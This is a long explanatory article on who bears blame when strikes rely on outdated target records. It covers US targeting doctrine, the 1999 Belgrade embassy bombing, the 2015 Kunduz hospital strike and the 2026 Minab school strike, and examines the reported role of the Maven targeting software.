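# Who is to blame when AI targeting aids work from outdated intelligence records

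## How a database record becomes a military target

Armed forces pick many of their targets from databases that intelligence analysts fill in over years, often long before a war starts. Each entry, called a target record, gives a place's location, its function and the intelligence that supports both. If an army moves out of a building and a school or clinic moves in, the entry becomes a stale record unless somebody corrects it. A stale record was once right, or believed to be right, but no longer matches the place it describes. Planners who rely on one can end up attacking people who have nothing to do with the war.

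Militaries now also use AI targeting aids, software that finds, ranks or describes possible targets for people to decide on. The software draws on the same databases and works much faster than a staff can. Admiral Brad Cooper leads US Central Command (CENTCOM), which runs American operations in the Middle East. He credits AI with doing hours or days of his planners' work in seconds, according to Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM*. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports on a Washington hearing where critics feared that human checking would not keep up. The hearing came after a US missile hit a school in Minab, Iran, on 28 February 2026. The school's building had once belonged to the military base next door.

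Any argument about blame for such a strike has to start with who writes the record, who uses it and who approves the attack.

### The record and its keepers

*Joint Publication 3-60* (2018), the Joint Chiefs of Staff's targeting manual for all the US armed services, defines a target as something that "performs a function for the adversary" and that commanders are considering for attack or other action. A building becomes a target because of what people do inside, and the Joint Chiefs admit that function is often difficult to discern. Analysts can measure a building's location from a photograph, but they usually have to infer its function, which can change even when the building does not.

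In a hypothetical case, an analyst in 2012 enters a long workshop on the edge of an army barracks in the database. The record contains its coordinates, an outline traced from satellite imagery, a code for its function (vehicle repair), links to pictures of trucks going in and out, and the date of the review. In 2016 a second analyst looks at newer pictures, finds nothing to change and updates the review date. In 2018 the army gives up the workshop. The town builds a wall between it and the barracks, cuts a gate onto the street and opens a clinic in the building, but nobody updates the record.

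Few people could have changed the record. Under the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Target Development Standards* (2016), the official store of records was the Modernized Integrated Database, which the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) managed. Each subject had a "responsible producer", an organization with authority over that part of the data, and only its accounts could create, update or delete records in the controlled store. Other analysts could keep their own entries in less controlled parts of the database, but to change an official record they had to send the responsible producer a request and wait for a review. This arrangement protects the data from careless edits, but it also prevents an analyst at a regional headquarters who notices the clinic's new gate from correcting the official record directly.

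The people who use the records mostly work elsewhere. Regional commands such as CENTCOM keep their own target databases and lists, tied to their war plans. For each possible target, staff open an electronic target folder, a set of linked web pages that holds the intelligence, planning and legal material. Popular Science's *The Pentagon won't say why its targeting manual was released online* describes the folder as the place for evidence that a building is, for example, an insurgent weapons cache and not a general store full of civilians. Several agencies may contribute to the folder. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which handles maps and imagery, provides the authoritative outlines of facilities. The Joint Chiefs of Staff make the joint force, the command that runs the campaign, responsible for ensuring that target intelligence from its supporting organizations meets its commander's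 requirements, even though another organization controls the record.

### Six phases from entry to strike

The 2018 manual, which is no longer the newest edition, describes targeting as a cycle of six phases, some of which can run at the same time. Reading current joint publications online requires a military access card, according to a chart from the Joint Chiefs of Staff (2025). By June 2026 the Pentagon had revised its targeting doctrine to allow AI a larger role in future, according to *媒体：五角大楼允许AI在未来军事目标选择中发挥更大作用* (2026), a summary of Western reporting by the Russian state outlet Sputnik. The summary mentions no change to the phases.

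In phase 1 the commander states what the force is to achieve and which kinds of target matter most. Suppose the aim is to stop the enemy's army from moving supplies by road. The commander also decides who may validate targets and who approves the final list, all before anyone has mentioned the workshop.

The record comes in at phase 2, target development. Analysts break the enemy's supply system into components, such as fuel, bridges, trucks and repair, and look for the places that provide each one. A search for vehicle repair turns up the old entry for a workshop. A targeteer, the staff specialist who prepares targets, nominates the workshop, opens a folder on it and works through the minimum data required for the basic and then the intermediate stage of development. The workshop joins a list of candidate targets.

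Candidate targets may then go through vetting, in which intelligence agencies such as the DIA and the CIA check the accuracy of the command's target record and give their view. The Joint Chiefs of Staff make this step optional. They intend it for targets that the commander thinks may be mischaracterized, or that may serve both civilians and the military, because vetting everything would strain the agencies and draw effort away from the risky cases. That is a sensible use of scarce analysts, but it depends on someone having doubts, and a tidy record of a vehicle workshop gives no one a reason to doubt it. An unfavorable response from the agencies does not bind the commander either. The responses are meant to clarify the risk, "not to reduce or share in the risk of a strike".

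The next step is validation, a check, usually by a board or similar body, that attacking the target is lawful and serves the commander's aims. An enemy army's repair shop passes easily. The board judges the building as the record describes it.

Planners also have a no-strike list of places that international law or the commander's own rules protect from attack, including hospitals, schools, embassies and religious sites. Staff are supposed to update it continuously. A separate restricted target list holds lawful targets that planners may attack only under certain conditions, such as not using cluster munitions. If the clinic is on the no-strike list, planners have two conflicting entries for the same building and a good reason to stop. They get no such warning if nobody has noticed the clinic.

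At the end of Phase 2, the air, land and naval components nominate validated targets for a coming period, and the staff merge the nominations into one prioritized list. They draw a line roughly where the available aircraft and weapons will run out. Suppose the workshop ranks just above that line.

In phase 3, specialists called weaponeers match weapons to targets, and trained staff estimate collateral damage, the harm to civilians and civilian property. Oak Ridge National Laboratory, part of the Department of Energy, produces the population density tables used in such estimates. The record lists everyone in the workshop as an army mechanic, so the estimate covers only the houses across the street. If the expected harm had exceeded the regional command's limit, the decision would have gone to the secretary of defense or the president.

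In Phase 4, the commander approves, rejects or amends the list as a whole, after a lawyer has advised on the consequences of various strikes. By this time the targeteers have condensed each folder into a short brief. The Joint Chiefs of Staff want the intelligence agencies to have another chance to raise concerns at this stage, especially if considerable time has passed since validation. This safeguard is useful, but it counts time from validation, so if a board validated the workshop last week from a record last reviewed in 2016, only seven days would count as having passed.

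Orders then go out, and in phase 5 the unit that will carry out the attack plans its mission. Shortly before the strike, staff do a target refresh, a new look at a planned target. They are to ask whether the target still contributes to the objectives and whether they have located it accurately. According to the manual, for planned targets these steps "simply confirm, verify, and validate previous decisions", although in some cases they lead to a change or a cancellation. If the target is a former workshop that is now a clinic, checking its location won't reveal the error, so someone has to look again at what people are doing there.

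In Phase 6, combat assessment, analysts judge the damage and recommend whether to strike again. In the invented case, the new pictures show ambulances at the gate.

### Planned targets and targets of opportunity

The workshop was a planned target, chosen through what the military calls deliberate targeting. Commanders know such a target exists and have an action against it scheduled or on call. Dynamic targeting deals with targets of opportunity, which come up during operations, usually within the current 24 hours. Crews and staffs follow a quicker sequence for these (find, fix, track, target, engage, assess). The same general standards of diligence apply, but the Joint Chiefs of Staff accept that a dynamic target may be described in less detail before the attack. Such a target counts as fully developed once there is enough intelligence to meet the operational and legal requirements.

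Outdated records are a greater risk for planned targets than for unexpected ones, even though planners have more time to check. A planned target can begin with an entry that is ten years old, and the extra time helps only if planners spend some of it on a fresh look at the building. People normally notice an unexpected target because a sensor has picked something up that day, so they are looking at the place as it is now. Many other kinds of mistake are probably more common when time is short, such as when a crew under pressure takes a farmer's truck for a missile launcher.

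"Unscheduled" targets fall between planned and dynamic ones. They are already on the approved lists, but the commander did not choose them for the current cycle, or nobody expected them to be available. If the situation changes, the force may attack one the same day. It then works from an old record, as with a planned target, but has little time, as with a dynamic one.

### Targeting aids and autonomous weapons

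Much of the public argument about AI in war concerns weapons that choose their own targets. The US policy on autonomous and semi-autonomous functions in weapon systems is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually known as Directive 3000.09. Under the definitions set out in Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, an autonomous weapon, once activated, can select and attack targets without further operator input. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only the individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected.

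An AI targeting aid does not fire weapons. Palantir's Maven Smart System, the US military's targeting and command software, can suggest targets and match weapons to them, but Pentagon policy still requires a person to select every target, as Defense One reports. Suppose such a system had put the workshop near the top of the list, an officer had agreed, and a missile had hit the coordinates. As a question about autonomous weapons, nothing would have gone wrong, because a person selected the target and the weapon hit it. The directive requires that weapon systems let people exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment", a phrase with no formal definition, but this requirement applies to the weapon and its operators and doesn't cover the age of the record on the officer's screen.

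The law of war and targeting doctrine apply to the strike on the workshop whether or not software was involved. But the targeting aid may not be covered by the special rules and testing that the Pentagon added for autonomous weapons because it thought the ordinary rules were not enough. In the war in Iran, AI was already advising on steps before and after anyone fired a weapon, and Just Security argues that policies centered on the weapon itself will come under strain.

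A presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered the Pentagon to review and update the directive within 90 days. US senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to the defense secretary that a hurried revision could shorten testing or limit commanders' and operators' ability to exercise judgment over the use of force. The deadline passed in early September, and the Pentagon does not appear to have published a replacement as of early December.

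### An error with many authors

Two duties in the law of war apply when attackers rely on an outdated record. The duty of distinction requires them to direct attacks only at military targets, never at civilians or civilian buildings. The duty to take feasible precautions requires them to take practicable steps to confirm that a target is military and to spare civilians. Both duties apply to people acting on incomplete information, so a false belief about a building does not by itself show that someone broke the law.

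In NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, a defense official places responsibility for the lawful use of any AI tool with "the human operator and the chain of command", and none with the software. This matches the vetting rule, under which the agencies advise and the commander carries the risk.

Yet the commander who approved the strike on the workshop did more or less what the doctrine asks. So did the analyst whose 2016 entry was correct when it was made. The responsible producer left the record unchanged for a decade, perhaps because it had thousands of others and nobody sent a change request. The board validated the information it had, and the software, if there was any, ranked the existing entry. The clinic might still be standing if any one of these steps had gone differently, so an investigator who singles one out has to say whether the blame is for helping to cause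 the strike, for missing an error that ordinary care would have caught, or for holding the office responsible for the result, whatever its holder knew. The commander plainly fits the last. Whether anyone fits the second depends on what they could have seen and how much time they had to look.

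## Earlier strikes that relied on old or missing records

American forces bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999 and a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, in 2015. AI did not help choose either target. US databases still listed the embassy at a site it had left in 1996. The military's no-strike list had the correct location for the hospital, but neither the planners nor the aircrew checked the list.

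### The Chinese embassy in Belgrade

In 1999 NATO was bombing Yugoslavia to stop its government's assault on the province of Kosovo. In March CIA officers began to consider a new target, the Belgrade headquarters of the Federal Directorate for Supply and Procurement, which helped equip the Yugoslav military. In June Under Secretary of State Thomas Pickering explained to the Chinese government what happened next, in *State Dept. Report on Accidental Bombing of Chinese Embassy*. In July CIA director George Tenet (1999) gave the House intelligence committee much the same account, in *DCI Statement on the Belgrade Chinese Embassy Bombing*. The two texts share whole passages, so their agreement is not independent confirmation, but both are fairly frank about the agencies' mistakes.

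The CIA had a street address for the directorate, Bulevar Umetnosti 2, but GPS-guided bombs need coordinates. An intelligence officer in Washington checked three maps, none of which marked the building, so the officer estimated its position with a method the US military teaches for finding distant objects in the field. The officer drew parallel lines to Bulevar Umetnosti from two hotels and a party headquarters about a mile to the east, wrongly assuming that house numbers on parallel streets lined up. The building the officer chose was the Chinese embassy, some 300 meters from the directorate.

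The target record was wrong from the start, and the embassy's own entry was out of date. Staff ran the coordinates through several databases to check for nearby embassies, hospitals, schools and places of worship. China had moved its embassy from Old Belgrade to the new building in 1996, but every database that mentioned it still gave the old site, about four miles away, so the search missed it. Satellite pictures showed no flag or seal. Tenet testified that a correct entry would have exposed the mistake. This seems right, because the search would then have found the embassy at the coordinates the staff were checking.

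American officials had visited the embassy at its new address, which was in the phone book. A 1997 intelligence report also gave the address, but the report was mainly about something else and nobody copied the address into a database. Tenet explained that analysts built the databases to catalog targets, and that foreign embassies got little attention because nobody meant to attack them. He also admitted that the agencies treated database upkeep as thankless work and often cut it first when resources were tight. *Secret CIA Document Spelled Out Intelligence Failures* (Hess, 2000) reported that a secret paper Tenet issued two months before the bombing listed better-kept databases among his top concerns.

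Defense Secretary William Cohen at first blamed "an outdated map", according to the Department of Defense's *Cohen Briefing on Chinese Embassy Bombing*. Tenet thought this overstated the map's role, because any city map goes out of date almost at once and planners should be able to rely on their databases. His point is fair about the later checks, but the officer drew the lines on a 1997 US government map that put the embassy in Old Belgrade and left the building on the real site unlabeled. A correct label there would probably have exposed the mistake on the first day.

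Several groups reviewed the target and none of them found the error. CIA staff discussed the nomination at three meetings, but nobody asked how the officer had located the building. The agency had never before assembled and proposed a complete target package on its own, and it had no guidelines for doing so. Nothing in the package warned that the location was an estimate, so reviewers at US European Command and on the Joint Staff took it as exact. For its database check, European Command compared the coordinates on the target sheet with those that a mapping analyst had put into the database, a procedure that Tenet called circular. The "no-hit" list of protected places repeated the embassy's old address because its compilers had not built it independently of the target databases. Agreement among these sources was therefore not evidence that the location was right.

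At the same hearing, Deputy Secretary of Defense John Hamre said that senior officers who approve a target normally ask about its military value and the risk of unintended damage, but not about the method used to locate it (Hamre, 1999, *Inadvertent Bombing of the Chinese Embassy in Belgrade, Yugoslavia, May 7, 1999*). He believed they would have questioned this target if its folder had described that method, and he suggested that future folders should do so.

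One intelligence officer had doubts about the target. Targeting was not part of his job, but he had come across the nomination by chance and remembered seeing, a few years earlier, that the directorate was a block away. On Tuesday 4 May he phoned an officer in Naples who was responsible for the target, and that evening he found information that supported his doubts. He did not manage to pass it on before he left for training on 6 and 7 May. When he returned to his office on Friday afternoon, he learned that the building was on the list for that night. He could not reach the officer he had spoken to earlier, and by the time he reached another in Naples, the bomber was already on its way. He tried to explain that the building might not be the headquarters. The people he spoke to said afterwards that they thought he meant it was still a legitimate target belonging to the directorate.

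Nobody raised the problem with a senior manager. Even this officer did not suspect that the target was an embassy, so he could not give Naples the one fact that would surely have stopped the strike. Representative Julian Dixon, the senior Democrat on the committee, thought the officer's calls had no bearing on how to fix the targeting process, since stopping the bombing by luck would not have shown that the process worked. He was right about luck, but the calls also showed that a person with good grounds for doubt had no quick way to pause a strike.

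Around midnight a B-2 bomber dropped five 2,000-pound GPS-guided bombs on the embassy, killing three Chinese journalists. The State Department counted 20 injured, while the later agreement on payments covered 27. Hamre described the bombing as the only case among more than 900 targets in which planners had placed a legitimate target in the wrong building. There may have been others, since the Pentagon had not yet found the cause of 14 of the campaign's 30 incidents of unintended damage, and a similar mistake that hit an ordinary office block might have attracted little notice without a foreign government to complain about it.

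The CIA dismissed one employee in April 2000 and punished six others, including a senior official and four managers, with measures ranging from oral warnings to letters of reprimand, according to The Independent's *CIA fires official over Chinese Embassy bombing*. Tenet praised the officer who had raised doubts. Swan's *CIA-Embassy* (2000), a Voice of America report, says the punishments barred raises and promotions for a year. A lawyer for one of the reprimanded men told Swan that they were scapegoats for a failure of the system. The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Spokesman on the Briefing by the US on its review results* (2000) gives a slightly different count, saying Washington told Beijing that eight CIA officers had been punished. All the reported punishments fell on the CIA, although Hamre had told Congress that the bombing was ultimately the Defense Department's error. Military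 reviewers in Europe and at the Pentagon had also missed the mistake.

In August 1999 the United States paid $4.5 million to the injured and the families of the dead. Officials called the payment voluntary and humanitarian to avoid acknowledging legal liability, according to Dumbaugh's (2000) report for Congress, *Chinese Embassy Bombing in Belgrade*. They also worried that talk of compensation might invite similar claims, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. to Pay $4.5 Million for Bombing of Chinese Embassy in Yugoslavia*. In December the two governments agreed that Washington would seek $28 million for the embassy building and that China would pay $2.87 million for damage rioters had done to American diplomatic buildings. Congress had not yet voted on the $28 million in April 2000, when China rejected the American explanation and again demanded punishment of those responsible.

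### The hospital in Kunduz

The Taliban captured the northern Afghan city of Kunduz on 28 September 2015. Two days later, American special forces and Afghan units began fighting their way back in and set up a strongpoint in the police chief's compound. The city's trauma hospital, run by Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF, or Doctors Without Borders), had been on CENTCOM's no-strike list since 28 October 2014. On 29 September 2015 MSF sent the hospital's coordinates to the military headquarters in Kabul, and staff emailed them to at least 35 people, according to U.S. Forces-Afghanistan's *Investigation Report of the Airstrike on the Medecins Sans Frontieres* (2016).

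The special forces wrote two plans for retaking parts of Kunduz. Lawyers at higher headquarters reviewed both, but nobody considered the no-strike list, and the planning procedure did not require anyone to. No plan specifically covered the night of the attack.

On the evening of 2 October an AC-130U gunship, an aircraft that circles a target while firing at it, took off 69 minutes early because troops had reported contact with the enemy. The crew missed its usual briefing and left without up-to-date maps and target information. A headquarters had emailed the hospital's location to an officer on board, but the email did not arrive and the headquarters never confirmed receipt. On the way a communications system failed, so the crew could not receive some of the information it would normally get in flight. Voice radio still worked, and the investigators thought the crew should have used it to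 ask its operations center about protected sites.

That night an Afghan unit planned to raid a compound of the Afghan intelligence service, which the Americans believed the Taliban held. The American commander on the ground had a controller radio the compound's coordinates to the aircraft. The crew had moved off to avoid an anti-aircraft threat, which made the sensors less precise, and the coordinates led to the middle of a field. The crew looked for a likely building nearby and found a large compound about 300 meters away, which was the hospital. Later, from directly overhead, they entered the coordinates again, saw the correct compound, and asked for a description of the target. The controller, who could see neither compound, relied on what the Afghans had said and described a walled compound with several buildings and an arched gate on the north side. The hospital fitted that description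 well enough, and the crew went back to treating it as the target.

They watched the hospital for 68 minutes without comparing its position with the no-strike list. One minute before firing, they sent the coordinates to a headquarters, where nobody acknowledged or plotted them. The gunship fired 211 rounds in half an hour, starting at 2:08 a.m. on 3 October. MSF staff and a UN office began raising the alarm at 2:19, but the commands took almost twenty minutes to work out which building the aircraft was hitting. The investigators counted 30 dead and 37 wounded. MSF later raised the number of dead to 42, which the US government had not verified, according to CENTCOM's *Summary of the Airstrike on the MSF Trauma Center in Kunduz, Afghanistan*.

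The investigation identified 16 service members, including a general, for possible discipline. CENTCOM (2016) reported that the measures included suspension, removal from command, letters of reprimand, counseling and retraining. No one faced criminal charges. American commanders made condolence payments to more than 170 people and families, and the Pentagon approved $5.7 million to rebuild the hospital.

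General John Campbell, who commanded US forces in Afghanistan, concluded that some of those involved had broken the rules of engagement and the law of armed conflict, but not that they had committed a war crime. The official reason was that the label is "typically reserved for intentional acts", and nobody involved had known that the building was a hospital. MSF's president, Meinie Nicolai, replied that it was incomprehensible that the Americans had not called off the attack in the circumstances they described (Common Dreams, 2016).

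The official reason covers only what people knew, but the investigators also asked what they should have known. They found that both the ground commander and the aircraft commander had "a duty to know, and available resources to know" that the compound was protected. Campbell approved their finding that neither man had distinguished between combatants and civilians. The ground commander had justified the attack as self-defense, but investigators called it a "response to a threat that did not exist", according to PBS's *Punishments but no criminal charges in U.S. attack on hospital*. The crew had seen no hostile act from anyone in the compound. Checking the missing list would probably have saved the hospital, but the order to fire would have broken the rules of engagement even if the aircraft had attacked the intended building.

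### Three faults that need different remedies

Nobody updated the embassy's entry in the databases. Checking more databases later in the process would not have revealed the error, since all of them had the same old address. Finding it required outside information, from a diplomat who had been to the building or a Belgrade phone book. After the bombing, the US government required officials to report whenever a foreign embassy moved, and promised to ask other governments where their buildings were. That is workable for embassies, because there are few of them and their governments want them to be found, but it would be much harder for every clinic and school in a country that might one day be at war. The organizations that keep the data and the leaders who decide how many people they can spare for it are mostly responsible for this failure to update records.

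In other cases somebody had the correct information, but it did not reach the right people or database. The 1997 report with the embassy's address and the doubting officer's phone calls are two examples. At Kunduz, the email to the gunship never arrived. MSF had also sent the coordinates of four sites, but the three that were not already on the no-strike list were not added until 23 October, nearly three weeks after the attack. A correction can fail this way even when many people receive it. The emails about the hospital had 35 or more names on them, and each reader could easily have assumed that someone else had passed the coordinates on. An investigator then has to find out who received the correction, whether that person had the authority to act on it, and whether anyone was responsible for confirming that it had arrived.

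The Kunduz planners had a correct no-strike list but did not consult it. Better upkeep of the database would not have helped, because the hospital's entry was already right. By the end of October 2015, the headquarters in Afghanistan had added the no-strike list to its planning procedure, and CENTCOM later reported that aircraft now had the list on board before takeoff. In this case, the blame falls more heavily on the people who planned and carried out the attack, and on the commanders who let them plan without the list.

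Software could do much to prevent strikes that happen because no one checked the no-strike list. A simple program that compared every proposed target with the list would have flagged the Kunduz hospital as soon as someone entered its coordinates. It would not have flagged the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, because the list would have placed the embassy four miles from its actual location.

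## The 2026 strike on the Minab school

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, US cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, a city in the southern province of Hormozgan. They killed more than 150 people, about 120 of them children. The US military appears to have mistaken the school for part of the naval base next door. As with the Chinese embassy, planners relied on information that was years out of date. This time they also had an AI targeting aid, Palantir's Maven Smart System.

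Satellite pictures and videos show fairly clearly what the building was and what hit it. How the building got onto the target list is harder to establish, because the Pentagon had not published its inquiry by late October and most of the public account of the planning comes from unnamed officials who spoke to Bloomberg, CNN and The New York Times.

### A school beside a naval base

People in Minab say the school building was a military building during the Iran-Iraq War, which ended in 1988. A satellite picture from 2013 shows it inside a compound belonging to the naval arm of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), a force separate from Iran's regular military. By October 2016, a wall divided the building from the rest of the compound. The building had its own three entrances, none with a military checkpoint. A picture from August 2017 shows a football pitch.

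Accounts of the case date the separation to between 2013 and 2017, probably because they relied on different pictures. The images show only that it happened after the 2013 picture was taken and by October 2016. The school may be older than the wall, since some investigators found that it had been open for more than ten years.

By 2018 the yard walls were pink on the girls' side and blue on the boys'. The school had a website and social media accounts. A UN fact-finding mission later called it a clearly identifiable civilian building and found no evidence of military use, according to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*. This is the best-supported part of the case because anyone can compare the pictures. An analyst who looked at a picture from 2018 or later and asked what the building was for would have had a good chance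 of recognizing a school.

The status of the base is less certain. Minab's mayor said it had closed about 15 years earlier and all the troops had left, but in January 2025 the IRGC's commander-in-chief opened a clinic in the same complex. If the mayor was right, the records were wrong about the base as well as the school.

### What the military's records showed

People involved in the Pentagon's internal review told Bloomberg that military records still labeled the school site as an IRGC facility, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). In March, The New York Times had traced the mistake to outdated data from the DIA. Human Rights Watch cites the newspaper's finding that CENTCOM officers created the target coordinates. The two news outlets gave the same explanation months apart, but their sources may overlap, and nobody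 has published the records.

The DIA had paid little attention to Iran's navy. Its analysts had concentrated on Iran's missiles, and on China and North Korea, according to The New York Times' *US at fault in strike on Shajarah Tayyebeh school in Iran*. The entry for the embassy in Belgrade had been similarly neglected. But once the war in Iran began, the president made the country's navy a leading target, so planners needed records that had been a low priority for years.

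*Провал разведки и технологий* (Калинин, 2026), published by the Ukrainian outlet Focus, recounts that Bloomberg also reported the military had used outdated satellite images. This would help explain why nobody noticed the school. An image taken before the wall went up would have matched the old entry, and a reviewer who compared the two would have become more confident that the entry was correct.

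According to one unconfirmed account, an analyst noticed the change in 2019 and recorded it in a tool that was not linked to the authoritative database of target records. If so, the military had the correct information almost seven years before the strike but failed to move it to where planners would see it. The same thing had happened to the 1997 intelligence report that gave the embassy's new address.

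CNN's reporting points to a later and more serious failure. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) says three sources told CNN that officials had bypassed repeated warnings to re-verify outdated intelligence, and that this contributed directly to the strike. Someone who ignores a warning about an old record is harder to excuse than someone who never received one. But the sources are anonymous, and it is not clear whether the warnings covered the school's own record or Iranian targets more generally.

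The UN mission gave another explanation for the attack, finding that the United States had relied on inadequately verified intelligence suggesting that a senior Iranian commander was at the site. Both explanations could be true. If a report placed a commander at the naval base, and an old record listed the school as one of the base's buildings, planners could have targeted the school because of both. Correcting the record might then have saved the school even if the report about the commander was correct.

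The mission had little access to the American side. It wrote to Washington three times and got no reply, according to *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (Shalev, 2026). Its findings about what planners knew are therefore weaker than its findings about the building and the missiles.

### The morning of 28 February

The attack came on a Saturday, which is a school day in Iran. The first bombs of the war fell around 9:45 a.m. At about 11:00 the school decided to close, and staff began phoning parents. According to Airwars (2026), a group that tracks civilian deaths in air strikes, many parents told reporters they had half an hour or less between the first notice and the explosion. Some were on their way to the school when the missiles hit.

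The UN mission placed the attack between 10:30 and 11:30. Fooziyeh Zakeri, a teacher who survived, said she was in the yard with her preschoolers at around 11:16 when the first missile hit the school steps. An Iranian news site put the strike at 11:20.

The mission's investigators counted seven detonation points across the school and the base, including direct hits on the center of the school. The first missile struck the lower floor, and the second hit the upper floor, where children had moved, according to YAC News' *UN investigators conclude the US committed war crimes in strikes on Minab* (2026). Iran's education ministry reported three strikes on the school. Two is probably right, since several survivors also described two, and people could easily have mistaken explosions at the base next door for a third.

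Witnesses disagree about the time between the two missiles. Zakeri thought it was less than a minute, and an 11-year-old pupil remembered a few seconds. A Red Crescent doctor said that after the first explosion the principal moved a group of children to the prayer room and called their parents, and that the second missile then hit that area. This would have taken several minutes. The doctor may have confused the calls about the closure, which staff made before the attack, with what happened after the first hit. If the gap was under a minute, the military had almost certainly planned both missiles together, and nobody had time to see what the first had done and call off the second.

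### Why the death tolls differ

Published death tolls range from about 150 to 182. Iranian officials raised their figures repeatedly in the first days, as rescuers dug through the rubble. State media reported 168 dead, the figure used in the Associated Press's *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*. Iran's ambassador to the UN said at least 175 people had died, according to The Independent's *Old intelligence and AI?* (2026).

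These early counts were probably too high because the condition of the bodies made it easy to count one person twice. An Iranian parliamentary spokesman said that about 40 percent could not be identified at first, and some families recognized a child by a hand or a sock. On 9 April Turkey's Anadolu Agency reported that Minab's prosecutor, Ebrahim Taheri, had lowered the toll from 168 to 156 after detailed investigations. The dead were 120 pupils, 26 teachers, seven parents, a school bus driver, a pharmacy technician from the clinic next door and a six-month-old fetus, without which the count would be 155.

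Airwars treats a government's list as unproven until it finds the same people in independent sources. It first confirmed at least 152 deaths this way. By October it had identified 157 of the dead by name, including 123 children, although its page still gives the earlier minimum further down. It also recorded at least 95 wounded.

Summaries of the UN mission's findings give different death tolls. EconoTimes reports 157 dead, 123 of them children. These figures match Airwars', so the mission may well have adopted them. Associated Press gives at least 178 dead for the two attacks that the mission attributed to the United States, on Minab and on a sports center in Lamerd. Subtracting the 22 who died in Lamerd leaves 156, the prosecutor's figure. The UN's news service gives approximate figures of more than 150 dead, about 120 of them children, in Global Issues' *UN fact-finding mission on Iran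 focuses on plight of civilians* (2026).

The highest death toll, 182, looks like a mistake. Egypt Independent attributes to Iranian state media a count of 168 children and 14 adults. But 26 teachers alone died, so someone probably mistook the early total of 168 deaths for the number of children.

AFP's *What we know about alleged strike on Iran school* (2026) reported in March that the agency had been unable to reach the site and that foreign media need explicit approval from the Iranian authorities to report. Every count of the dead therefore depends on Iranian officials, journalists and families. Still, the government lowered the toll by 12, which it would be unlikely to do if it wanted to inflate the figure, and Airwars' list of names is within one of the prosecutor's total. A toll of 156 or 157 is therefore fairly reliable.

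### Who fired the missiles

President Trump at first blamed Iran and later suggested that Iran had Tomahawks, the American cruise missile seen in video of the attack. Weapons specialists confirmed the missile type for the UN mission. The investigative group Bellingcat found that one video was filmed from a construction site opposite the base. It shows a missile diving almost vertically into the compound. Neither Iran nor Israel has Tomahawks, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). This evidence doesn't depend on either side's account, and it leaves little doubt that the missiles were American.

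The mission also concluded that the missiles were aimed at the school building. Tomahawks are precise, and while one stray missile might have hit the building, two hits are hard to explain as an accident. The finding fits a bad record better than a malfunction. It does not mean that anyone meant to kill children, since a crew that believed it was firing at a naval headquarters would have aimed just as carefully. The mission considered the failure to verify the target reckless and found reasonable grounds to believe that the attack was a war crime.

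American officials have said much less on the record. According to Shalev, Admiral Cooper acknowledged on 19 May that the Pentagon's inquiry had "correlated" the strike with an American missile. According to Airwars, the official wording was that the attack correlated with US strikes on an IRGC base. Under either wording, officials placed American missiles at the scene without admitting that the missiles killed the children. In June Trump said that nobody had attacked the school on purpose.

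Officials were more direct in private. The Intercept's *Pentagon Report* (2026) says that by 11 March two of them had described preliminary findings that the United States carried out the attack. A July reconstruction by Associated Press (2026) cites another official who said the military had evidence almost immediately that the school site had been struck. The unnamed officials deserve more trust than usual on this point, because the physical evidence supports them and they were contradicting their own president.

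The White House and the State Department dismissed the UN report in September, mainly by attacking the Human Rights Council, which had set up the mission. In the responses the Associated Press reported, neither disputed the evidence about the missiles or the building.

### The pace of the first day

O'Connor (2026) reports in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* that Maven helped attack more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. That is about one every minute and a half. CENTCOM had hit 5,500 targets by 11 March, The Philadelphia Inquirer reported, and O'Connor puts the total at 13,000 after a month.

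The rate of fire alone does not explain the mistake. The school was on the list for the opening day, so staff could have checked it before the war began, though they may not have had long. Bloomberg's sources said that in the last days of February Trump asked for an overwhelming opening assault, which shortened the time for compiling targets. They also said that Maven had reduced work on proposed target lists from hours in earlier conflicts to minutes.

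Staff could use the hours saved by faster list-making to look at the buildings. If commanders instead use the time to add more targets, each target gets less attention than before. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official now at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, told O'Connor that militaries were using these systems mainly to generate as many high-value targets as possible. If CENTCOM used Maven this way, most of the saved time probably went into adding targets.

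CENTCOM also had specialists in civilian harm, whose job was to look for people and places that an attack might endanger. According to Bloomberg's sources, they did not assess the school site before the strike. Bloomberg linked this to staff cuts and to decisions about the team's role. By one unconfirmed count, the team shrank from ten people to one. More broadly, an inspector general reported that the military no longer had the people or tools to comply with two federal laws on civilian casualties.

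The specialists might have missed the school too, especially if they had been given the same outdated images. But they would have begun by asking which civilians were nearby, and they could have found the school's website and painted walls. One person could not have made those checks for 1,000 targets. Senior leaders decided to cut the team before any targeteer opened the folder on Minab, and that decision affects how much blame belongs to the staff who were left.

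### What the software did

In the first weeks, reporters could say little about AI's part in the strike. Five people told The Washington Post that American and Israeli forces were using Maven in the war, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer, but this does not show that they used it to choose the school. The New York Times reported that investigators had considered whether AI models or other data-processing programs were to blame. It also reported that Claude, a language model made by Anthropic, worked with Maven to identify points of interest for intelligence officers but did not create targets directly.

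Bloomberg's investigation in September made the most specific claims about Maven so far. Its sources said that Maven had included the school among the sites it recommended for attack on the first day, and that some CENTCOM staff trusted its recommendations too much. The sources were involved in the internal review and were well placed to know, but outsiders cannot check what they meant without the review itself.

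"Recommended" could mean that Maven examined images or other intelligence and identified the building as military, or that it took an existing entry already labeling the site as an IRGC facility and placed it on a list with hundreds of others. The second seems more likely, given what the same sources said about the records. In that case the software did not create the error, and an officer working through the database by hand could have picked the same building. Maven would have moved the entry through the targeting process quickly and made it look as though it had been checked.

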